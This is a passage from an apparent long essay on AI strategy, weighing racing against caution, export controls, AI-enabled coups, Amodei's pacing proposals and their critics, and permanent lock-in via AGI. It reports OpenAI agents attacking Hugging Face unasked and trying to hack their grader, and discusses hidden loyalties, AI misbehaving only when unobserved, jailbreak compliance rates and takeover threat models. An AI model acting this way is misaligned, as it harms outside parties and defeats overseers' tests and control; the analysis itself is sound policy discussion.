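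Amodei complained in the same essay that American policymakers had largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation. Five months later he saw more willingness to act. Congress was considering bills to tighten the chip controls, and Amodei wanted the law to go further by requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block unsafe ones. In its May paper, Anthropic had argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

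### Getting ahead without going faster

A country can stay ahead by speeding up its own AI development, but it can also slow its rivals down or improve the institutions that will control its AI. Of these, only speeding up conflicts directly with caution.

Export controls are the main way to slow a rival. Amodei called chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. But the existing controls have gaps. Anthropic described a case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent banned chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Many laboratories also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories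 have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models.

A developer also has to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. Aschenbrenner feared that China could steal an automated AI researcher, take fewer precautions and reach superintelligence first. The caution frame gives just as much reason for good security, since a theft can quickly undo years of careful work.

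Slowing a rival has drawbacks under the caution frame. Chip controls can create the mistrust that Karnofsky wanted governments to reduce, and they don't slow the leader. If China has fewer chips, American companies have more room to be careful, but they may still release products as fast as before.

The case for better institutions is the easiest for both camps to accept. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that helping a country get ahead in AI could make things better or worse, but that giving it more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers seemed robustly good. Amodei's June essay suggests that courts or a legal panel could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons, and that a ban could keep those weapons out of domestic policing. It also suggests ending the government's right to buy people's data in bulk for surveillance, and giving anyone facing government action AI advice as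 good as the government's own. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that the United States should automate its military and government to stay ahead of China, but only if it upgrades the safeguards against abuse at the same time.

### Picking the wrong leader

Karnofsky warned that people are overconfident about who the good guys are, and Amodei has drawn this criticism. A writer in Current Affairs called Amodei's view of international relations shockingly simplistic, saying it divides countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. The writer also objected that Amodei was helping to arm the world's most lethal military under a president who had just invaded another country.

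Amodei replies that he singles out China because no other country combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state to the same degree. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also put democracies second on his list of those who might use AI to seize power, ahead of undemocratic countries other than China that have large data centres, and ahead of AI companies, which by implication include his own.

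This reply works better for countries than for companies. Wanting to keep the lead in a democracy, where voters and courts can correct mistakes, is no reason to prefer one American laboratory to another. A donor who speeds up a favoured laboratory still has to judge its leaders.

Even for countries, repression does not imply aggression, since a government can oppress its own citizens without attacking anybody else. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI, but answers that this would be terrible enough. If several powers had equally good AI, none could conquer the others, but each might repress its own population as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. That is a good reason to care about what happens inside China, but a weaker reason for the United States to race, because an American lead would not by itself free anyone there.

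### Racing and carelessness

Supporters of the competition frame largely accept that a close race makes developers careless. Anthropic expects that laboratories in such a race would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and that governments would hesitate to regulate them. Aschenbrenner thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The competition camp concludes that the better side should extend its lead, while the caution camp concludes that everyone should slow down.

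Anthropic also argues that China, the likely alternative leader, is less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common method for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and openness, and provide little evidence about whether either country could control a misaligned system.

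A lead makes AI safer only if it is longer than the delay safety requires and the leader uses it for safety. Neither condition clearly holds. A lead of several months would barely cover the six-month delay Aschenbrenner imagined, and American companies are also racing one another, so one that pauses to be careful can lose to another. Amodei wants the law to bind them all, which is sensible, but in January he complained that policymakers had rejected milder rules. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* criticised him for treating the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to run it.

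In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the coalition strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. He is right if the winner cannot control the AI it has built, but his objection is much weaker if it can. This brings the two sides back to their disagreement about alignment.

### Talking a race into existence

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the dangerous world it describes. The essay borrows a distinction from the scholar Nathan Sears: people who see a threat as one to the nation turn to military force and deterrence, while people who see it as one to humanity look for cooperation and shared restraint. Sears thought people failed to remove several threats to human existence in the twentieth century because the national view kept prevailing.

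This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between competition and caution. The critic's fear also resembles Karnofsky's worry that an American national project would prompt other governments to start their own. Aschenbrenner described the Chinese government as not yet awake to advanced AI, and a loud American campaign to win might wake it.

He expected China to recognise AI's importance anyway, once it saw AI doing the work of software engineers and companies spending trillions on computing. Some evidence supports this. According to Anthropic, China began its big state programmes for the chip industry years before the United States restricted chip sales. But a country can want its own chips without racing all-out to superintelligence, so the critic may be right about how fast and how desperately China competes, even if it would have competed in any case.

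In the top row of the table, which uses invented numbers, racing helped because it raised the better side's chance of leading to 70%. If the rival speeds up just as much, the chance stays at 50% while the danger still grows, and the expected value falls from 63 to 56.

### A coup by the leader

Fear of a foreign dictatorship is an argument for an American lead, but that lead could also help someone set up a dictatorship at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, examined how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that such a coup could happen in an established democracy.

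The danger comes from the same change that would strengthen a dictator. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and enough refusals can stop them. AI systems that outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could replace those people. Forethought identified several risk factors:

- an institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally;
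- somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system, which would be hard to detect even after the government had come to depend on it;
- a few people could have the most dangerous capabilities to themselves.

In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson described how AI might enable a takeover. Plotters could gain control of the existing armed forces, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled army. An elected leader could also use AI to gradually dismantle the checks on their office, with no single day on which a coup took place.

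To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several other groups. They also recommend that governments limit their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

A supporter of competition can accept all of this and reply that these protections are far more likely in a democracy than in China. That is probably true, but it doesn't remove the conflict with the rest of the strategy. The report counts the concentration of capabilities in one project as a risk factor, whereas the competition camp wants a large lead to allow time for safety. The country could be far ahead while several of its companies stay level with each other, which would make a coup harder. But those companies would then be racing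 closely, and each would have the reasons to hurry that the national lead was supposed to remove.

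## Positions that combine the two frames or reject the choice

Many people who fear both a careless race and a bad winner hope that a careful developer will gain a lead now and use it to work on safety later. Karnofsky mentioned this plan on Cold Takes in 2021. In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), he took up the problem behind it by imagining a company that is close to building extremely powerful AI and can't be sure the AI is safe. The company may cause a catastrophe if it rushes, but if it waits, someone less careful may cause one instead. He compared this to a race across a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

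He hoped that careful developers would together always be strong enough to stop careless ones from deploying misaligned AI, or to stop that AI from doing catastrophic damage. Careful developers therefore can't simply drop out, because careless ones would then have the most powerful systems. Once the careful developers had AI they could trust, they would need to use it quickly, for example to fix security holes or to watch for dangerous projects elsewhere.

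### A nine-month lead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company will reach a dangerous level of capability nine months before a rival that takes no precautions. Making systems at that level safe takes twelve months, and researchers can start only when they have such systems to study. If the leader stops at that level to do this work, the rival will catch up three months before the work is done. The leader must then either go ahead with unsafe systems or let the rival overtake it.

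A sprint might solve this. If the leader gets there in 18 months and the rival still takes 33, the lead grows to 15 months, three more than the work requires. But the rival may notice the sprint and speed up too.

| | Leader reaches the dangerous level | Rival reaches it | Time for safety work | Compared with the 12 months needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sprint | month 24 | month 33 | 9 months | 3 months short |
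| Sprint, rival does not react | month 18 | month 33 | 15 months | 3 months to spare |
| Sprint, rival speeds up | month 18 | month 29 | 11 months | 1 month short |

In the bottom row the leader still runs out of time, and the rival arrives four months sooner than if nobody had sprinted.

The argument for sprinting assumes that safety work can't start early. If researchers can do a third of it on weaker models, only eight months of work remain when the leader reaches the dangerous level, and the original nine-month lead is enough. The argument is therefore strongest if researchers can learn little until they have very advanced systems.

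A leader that makes its own AI safe in time still has a rival developing AI. The leader also has to use its lead to persuade the rival to adopt the same precautions, or to get a government to stop the rival. Karnofsky thought that in the worst case governments might have to take drastic action against dangerous projects on the basis of limited information.

### What the plan requires

The plan works only if the lead is real, its holder knows how long it is and is willing to use it up, and the effort to gain it doesn't make rivals speed up. It is hard to be confident of any of these conditions.

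An American company may be many months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company, and it can suddenly lose either lead if someone steals its model's weights. Companies also keep their best models secret for a while, so a leader has to guess how far behind the others are. If it underestimates the gap, it will skimp on safety unnecessarily.

It also has to recognise the dangerous stage. Karnofsky warned that training an AI not to misbehave may teach it to misbehave only when nobody can stop it. Making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to trust with great power, and a company that had done only the former might believe it had done the latter.

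Willingness to slow down may be the hardest condition to meet. Doing so costs money, and Karnofsky pointed out that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for refusing to deploy a profitable but dangerous system. He also thought a company could easily believe that its own systems were safer than everyone else's. Such a company can always find a reason to keep its lead for another few months before slowing down.

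Even a leader who meets all these conditions may fail. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky's more detailed treatment of the problem, describes an imaginary company called Magma that has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI in a world much like today's. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* gives two rough estimates, one from each author, of Magma's chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI: 25% and 56%. It also gives their guesses that a twofold change in the effort to reduce the risk would alter it by only 3% or 0.4% in relative terms. If these personal estimates are anywhere near right, a few more months of lead would add much less safety than people who favour the plan tend to hope.

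### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic is the real company that comes closest to following this plan. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026) described the company's position as arguably the strongest of any AI laboratory. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

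He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the time. He compared studying the alignment of that period's models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called today's models a gold mine of insight and believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His strategy therefore relies on the assumption in the example above, that the most useful safety work has to wait for advanced systems.

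Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
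- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Companies would still train new models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) explained why a company with these fears builds AI at all. Amodei hoped to create a "race to the top", in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He wrote that a company in the lead can do more to improve others' practices, but admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

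This admission matters because the strategy does good only if the better practices outweigh the acceleration. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but an outsider can't easily tell how much other companies have changed because of Anthropic, or how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because they had to keep up.

He also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

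Amodei agrees with the caution frame about speed and with the competition frame about who should lead. He wants an extra year or two, but in May the American lead over China was perhaps only several months. Anthropic hoped that tighter export controls could lengthen that lead by 2028, but the swarm he feared could arrive in 2027. Unless the controls work sooner, he needs either an agreement with China or a lot of luck to get the extra time.

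### Pausing before racing

The day after the second essay, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI and proposes policies for it. He would have governments and companies try the following, in this order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious.
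2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.
3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

The last step looks a lot like Amodei's strategy. Lifland would take it after cooperation has failed, whereas Amodei would keep developing AI while governments try to cooperate.

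Lifland and Amodei differ mainly because they disagree about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. No American lead is nearly that long, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He read Amodei as implying that a slowdown in the US might be enough.

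A pause uses up some of the lead if China doesn't join in. Suppose the United States spends four months of its nine-month lead on talks that fail. If making AI safe takes six months, the country may have given up a lead that would have been long enough. If it takes several years, nine months would not have been enough anyway, so risking four of them for the chance of a deal was sensible. Alignment researchers could also keep working on existing models during the talks, so the four months need not be entirely lost.

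Lifland supported much of Amodei's proposed legislation. He also liked the waiting periods, but expected that at the length Amodei suggested, they would delay the most important milestones by months rather than years.

### Whether this is an excuse to race

Other critics doubt that Anthropic will slow down when it matters. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. Anthropic launched its share offering the next day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the offering raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

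Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the Center accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center also cited Anthropic's removal in February 2026 of its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more capable.

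The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said they share a fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The statement is therefore good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they want AI development to slow down.

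The February change is more troubling, because the plan to lead first and slow down later needs a leader who will slow down. A promise to pause alone if things became dangerous enough gave outsiders some reason to expect the leader would. Karnofsky may be right that a lone pause achieves little, but a company that will slow down only when its rivals do now depends on its ability to persuade them, rather than on its lead, to provide time for safety.

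Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered the common excuse that nobody can stop the race, so it is better for a safer company to take part (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res, 2026). He wasn't sure whether this justifies building something that threatens everyone's life, but he had no doubt that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to race.

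After a researcher resigned and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said the company had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. According to Constantin (2026), *I take responsibility*, Amodei replied in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese state control. Amodei added in his November essay that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission.

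Four months is a long delay in this industry, and it is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety before sales. But a company can hold back a release and still use the model in its own research. Anthropic has since begun to experiment with limits on that research too. Lifland reported that the company would wait 14 days before using new models for AI research and delay one large training run by six weeks. He welcomed these steps but thought they would gain little time.

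Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether Amodei should be making such decisions. He thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also thought that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic. He was especially sceptical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power, he argued, because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas evaluators invited by Anthropic may earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn and end up applying for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

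Amodei's second essay partly answers this. He proposed that the law require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block both the release and the internal use of dangerous models. If Congress passed such a law, it would supply the legal force Karpf found missing, but it would do less to settle his worry about companies shaping their own regulation. Anthropic had drafted a bill that leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no bill because it would have overridden so much state law.

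Karpf also mentioned that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace. In 2025 Karnofsky had thought that too many of the players didn't want to slow down. A favourable response doesn't commit Altman or Musk to slowing down, but if they mean it, Karnofsky's main reason for racing carefully is weaker than it was.

Anthropic's supporters and critics also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks the company is great if the dangers are difficult but its methods can handle them, and that things look grim for everyone if the dangers are much harder than that. According to the summary of a 2025 interview by Wiblin, Karnofsky saw roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity remains reckless. At those odds, a company that makes the race somewhat safer could do an enormous amount of good. Someone who thinks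 even careful racing almost always ends in disaster will see the same company as one more competitor taking that risk.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both frames are mistaken to expect a fairly short period in which AI becomes powerful enough to decide the future. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. If they are right, there is neither a decisive lead to race for nor a sudden danger to slow down for.

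"AI as Normal Technology" argued that a new AI method has little effect until it becomes a useful product and people reorganise their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. Generative AI seemed to spread faster, and one study found that 40% of American adults were using it in August 2024. But most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

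Narayanan and Kapoor also found the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. In their view, the important quality is power, the ability to change the world, which humans have always gained by using tools. They accepted that AI's capabilities would probably keep increasing, but thought people could prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Operators can give each system access only to what it needs, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. They expected market forces to encourage such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

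"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that racing each other can make companies careless, but treats this as an old problem that regulators can solve one industry at a time. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The paper excludes military AI, however. Fear of a decisive military advantage is the main reason people give for an international race, so the paper's argument doesn't address much of the competition frame.

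*AI as Normal Technology* recommends making society more resilient and helping AI spread. It warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides on the same work, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

The events of 2026 only partly fit this view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the benefits and risks of AI to come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outside company while being graded on a task, not serving customers. Better-enforced limits on what the agents could reach are, however, the kind of control the two recommend. OpenAI's failure to keep its agents under control is also awkward for their view because the company already had strong commercial reasons to do so.

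They also thought AI would take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The mixed evidence from Google DeepMind and METR mostly fits this view, but Amodei's account of a drastic speed-up since the summer fits it less well.

The theory that AI will be adopted slowly may hold for medicine but not for software. Mozilla was quick to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix security flaws in Firefox. Programmers can test a fix almost immediately, whereas hospitals and courts need much longer to find out whether a new system works. This difference in speed would be a problem for hospitals, because attackers could use AI against their computers before the hospitals had adopted it themselves.

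Lifland's colleagues replied at length in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They disputed that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it. If they are right, resilience that takes decades to build will come far too late. Resilience is worth having either way, since secure software would help against ordinary criminals as well as a swarm of rogue agents.

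### What helps under either frame

In 2021 Karnofsky listed several actions that he thought would help whichever frame was right. One was technical research on alignment, such as working out how AI systems reason or stopping them from making terrible judgements when somebody tries to fool them. A careful developer needs this knowledge, and so does a country that wins a race, because it can't use AI it can't control. He also wanted research on the strategic questions he had left open, more thoughtful and inclusive governments, and more people in governments and AI companies who took these concerns seriously.

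These actions are safer than picking a side, but some of them can backfire. Karnofsky's examples of alignment research included training AI on human feedback to teach it preferences that are hard to define. Companies later used this kind of training to turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in more money and sped up the race. Spreading the word has a similar drawback, because it could prompt the reckless national project that Karnofsky later worried about.

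His 2022 essay adds that companies can prepare by practising deciding case by case what to publish, which keeps dangerous methods from careless developers and also protects a lead. They can also appoint executives and directors who can turn down a profitable but dangerous decision. Such leaders matter under both frames, because a cautious company has to be able to stop and the winner of a race has to be able to use its position well.

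Karnofsky (2021) ended his series with *Call to vigilance*, in place of the usual call to action. He thought money alone would not achieve much, because too few people were working on the problem or knew what to do about it. Even if someone sent $1 trillion to the right place, he wrote, nobody could relax. He therefore asked readers to do whatever robustly good things they could, and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came.

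## Can AI make an outcome permanent?

Both frames get much of their urgency from the idea that transformative AI could make some outcomes permanent. No government or ideology has lasted forever, so people under a bad one could hope that they or their descendants would replace it. As long as that remains true, the world could eventually recover from a reckless transition or a bad actor winning the competition, provided humanity survived. But if AI made it possible to entrench a government or ideology permanently, the effects of a mistake in the next few decades could last longer than anything people have built so far.

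### What counts as lock-in

In ordinary path dependence, early events affect later ones without fixing them permanently. Sweden drove on the left for about two centuries, but it switched to the right in 1967 even though switching was expensive. Lock-in is an extreme form of path dependence, in which some feature of the world will very probably last for an extremely long time.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define the moment of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*. Before that moment, it is notably uncertain how some important feature of the long-run future will turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real chance. The probabilities are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, without being able to predict the weather or the genes of future people. This definition covers human extinction and "global value lock-in", in which everyone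 with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years.

Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. The difference between his definition and the newer one matters when somebody could change things but never will. For example, a ruler might hand power to AI systems that could free everyone tomorrow but won't. It is unclear whether change is "impossible" in that case, but an observer could still predict that it won't happen. The newer definition also has a drawback, because it treats a rash decision the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for centuries and is still willing to listen.

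### Storing values and carrying them out

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that people could use AGI to store values exactly, build institutions that carry them out faithfully and protect those institutions from disruption. These claims are about feasibility, and the paper says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

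Storage is the easiest part. Imagine keeping three copies of a single bit, a yes or a no, and correcting them once a day to whatever the majority says. Each copy has a one in a million chance of flipping on a given day, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip. For any particular pair the chance is one in a trillion, and there are three pairs, so the total is about three in a trillion. Over very long periods, two more copies make an enormous difference:

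| Copies of the bit | Chance of a wrong majority on one day | Chance of an error within a million years | Chance of an error within a billion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in a million | almost certain | almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | about 0.1% | about 67% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 trillion | about 1 in 270 million | about 1 in 270,000 |

A mind would need a huge number of bits, but computer memory is very reliable. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden used an error rate of about one per 67 billion bits per day. At that rate, storing five copies of every bit would give a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without a single error. Keeping five such backups in different places would protect the data against earthquakes and careless staff, and would take 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of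 a civilisation's data, but a small one for a few crucial files.

AI could let a regime's founders preserve far more of their views than a written constitution can. The people who wrote the Bible didn't record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would think of a new technology. An AI could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and later generations could ask it what the founders would have wanted.

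A perfect record of a regime's values has no effect unless an aligned AI acts on it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime that already dominated the world would face an easier alignment problem than today's companies do. It could use human-level AI, and it could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. Approximate loyalty might also be enough, since a ruler may prefer an AI that mostly shares his values to a long line of human heirs. According to the paper, if people never solve alignment but keep building more capable AI, misaligned systems would probably rule the world, and their rule could be just as permanent.

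An AI that starts out loyal may still change as it learns. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI values are similar, new experience could shift them. To counter this, a regime could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell them the facts in different orders and see whether they agree. If some argument kept corrupting them, the regime could forbid anyone to discuss it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that its AI never faced an unfamiliar question.

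Majority voting works much less well for judgement than for storage, because copies of one AI can share the same flaw. If one situation in a million triggers a mistake in all three copies, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy would be. The paper relies on voting only for random drift, and on testing and supervision for the rest. But a disloyal system might recognise situations that its testers could not fake, and misbehave only in those. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate drift. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out every source of drift.

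### Why past regimes fell

The last step is to prevent disruption. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons governments have been unstable and argues that AI could weaken or remove each of them.

Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also upset a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but its government wanted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals. AI wouldn't automatically create such a government, and the authors claim only that a large enough part of the world could set one up if it wanted to.

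Ageing and death eventually force every ruler to hand over power. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, and backups would protect them from assassination. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Longer lives alone would therefore do little to make dictatorship permanent.

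New technologies change what people value. Farming brought large groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end if a society had invented everything important. Even before that, a coalition with unlimited loyal AI would probably be too strong for its opponents to defeat with a new invention.

An internal revolt needs either soldiers who refuse orders or rebels strong enough to win without their help. Loyal AI would replace the soldiers, and constant surveillance could stop the rebels. By one estimate, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, far more than most people earn, so universal surveillance depends on much cheaper computing. But instead of watching everyone, a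 regime might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

Natural disasters matter less, but over a million years the risk would add up. The paper cites an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If that risk never changed, the chance of surviving a million years would be only 37%. According to the paper, an AI civilisation would probably be much hardier, because the greatest danger from asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and computers can run on nuclear power.

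They were especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. Surviving for trillions of years would require space travel and might bring it into contact with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they thought it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### MacAskill's case that it could happen soon

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considered what is likely rather than what is feasible. He saw no sharp line between lock-in and other path dependence. In his view, an event matters if it could easily have gone differently, its effects can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we should expect the future to be.

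Some of the mechanisms MacAskill described would give people more control over the future. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and restart the original version to check its successors, as if Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. MacAskill imagined a Soviet Union in which Stalin filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could design their successors, most of whom would probably be AI, to share their values. They could also alter their own minds. A zealot, for example, might choose to make himself unable to doubt his religion, whatever the evidence.

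Other mechanisms would remove the surprises that have upset earlier plans. Technological progress would slow as people ran out of things to invent. One country might become too powerful for any other to challenge. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that everyone kept what they had. If that were true of star systems, whoever claimed them first could hold them indefinitely. MacAskill thought the claiming of star systems could begin surprisingly soon after an explosion in AI progress, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy might take only as much energy as the sun gives off in minutes or hours.

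Lock-in can happen in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, reaching what MacAskill called "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and that chance halves with each new period, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10%, the regime will eventually fall, and it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years when each period is twice as long as the last.

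MacAskill estimated, from personal judgement rather than calculation, that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so he expects events before 2100 to settle about a third of that uncertainty. If the future will be either wonderful or worthless, with equal odds today, a fall of a third would mean that the odds move to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other, by 2100. That would be a very large change for one century, though most of the uncertainty would remain.

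He expected most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a permanent concentration of power. This challenges people who think that only extinction has permanent effects. Many of them also fear an AI takeover, but AI that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. To call this bad for the long-run future, they have to believe that today's events can affect what a civilisation is like, as well as whether one exists. They then have little reason to insist that it makes no lasting difference whether the United States or China dominates the world.

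How soon AI could make an outcome permanent depends heavily on how soon it speeds up research. In a summary of Forethought's paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three.

### Rivals that prevent lock-in

Karnofsky considered lock-in one of the two weakest points in his series, and in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he admitted that he had treated it in a "pretty hand-wavy" way. He thought technology could remove most sources of change, but was less sure that it could end competition between societies, since even a government with total control at home could be attacked from outside. Competition might end if one power gained an enormous lead, if the great powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend.

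If competition continued, the future could still be predictable, because the most aggressive competitors might fill the galaxy. Karnofsky contrasted this with a world that stayed open to change, perhaps because people had deliberately protected its diversity. He pointed out that if events this century determine which of these worlds we get, the century is extremely important even if nobody locks in particular values. And if lock-in turned out to be impossible, this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the handover to something very unlike itself.

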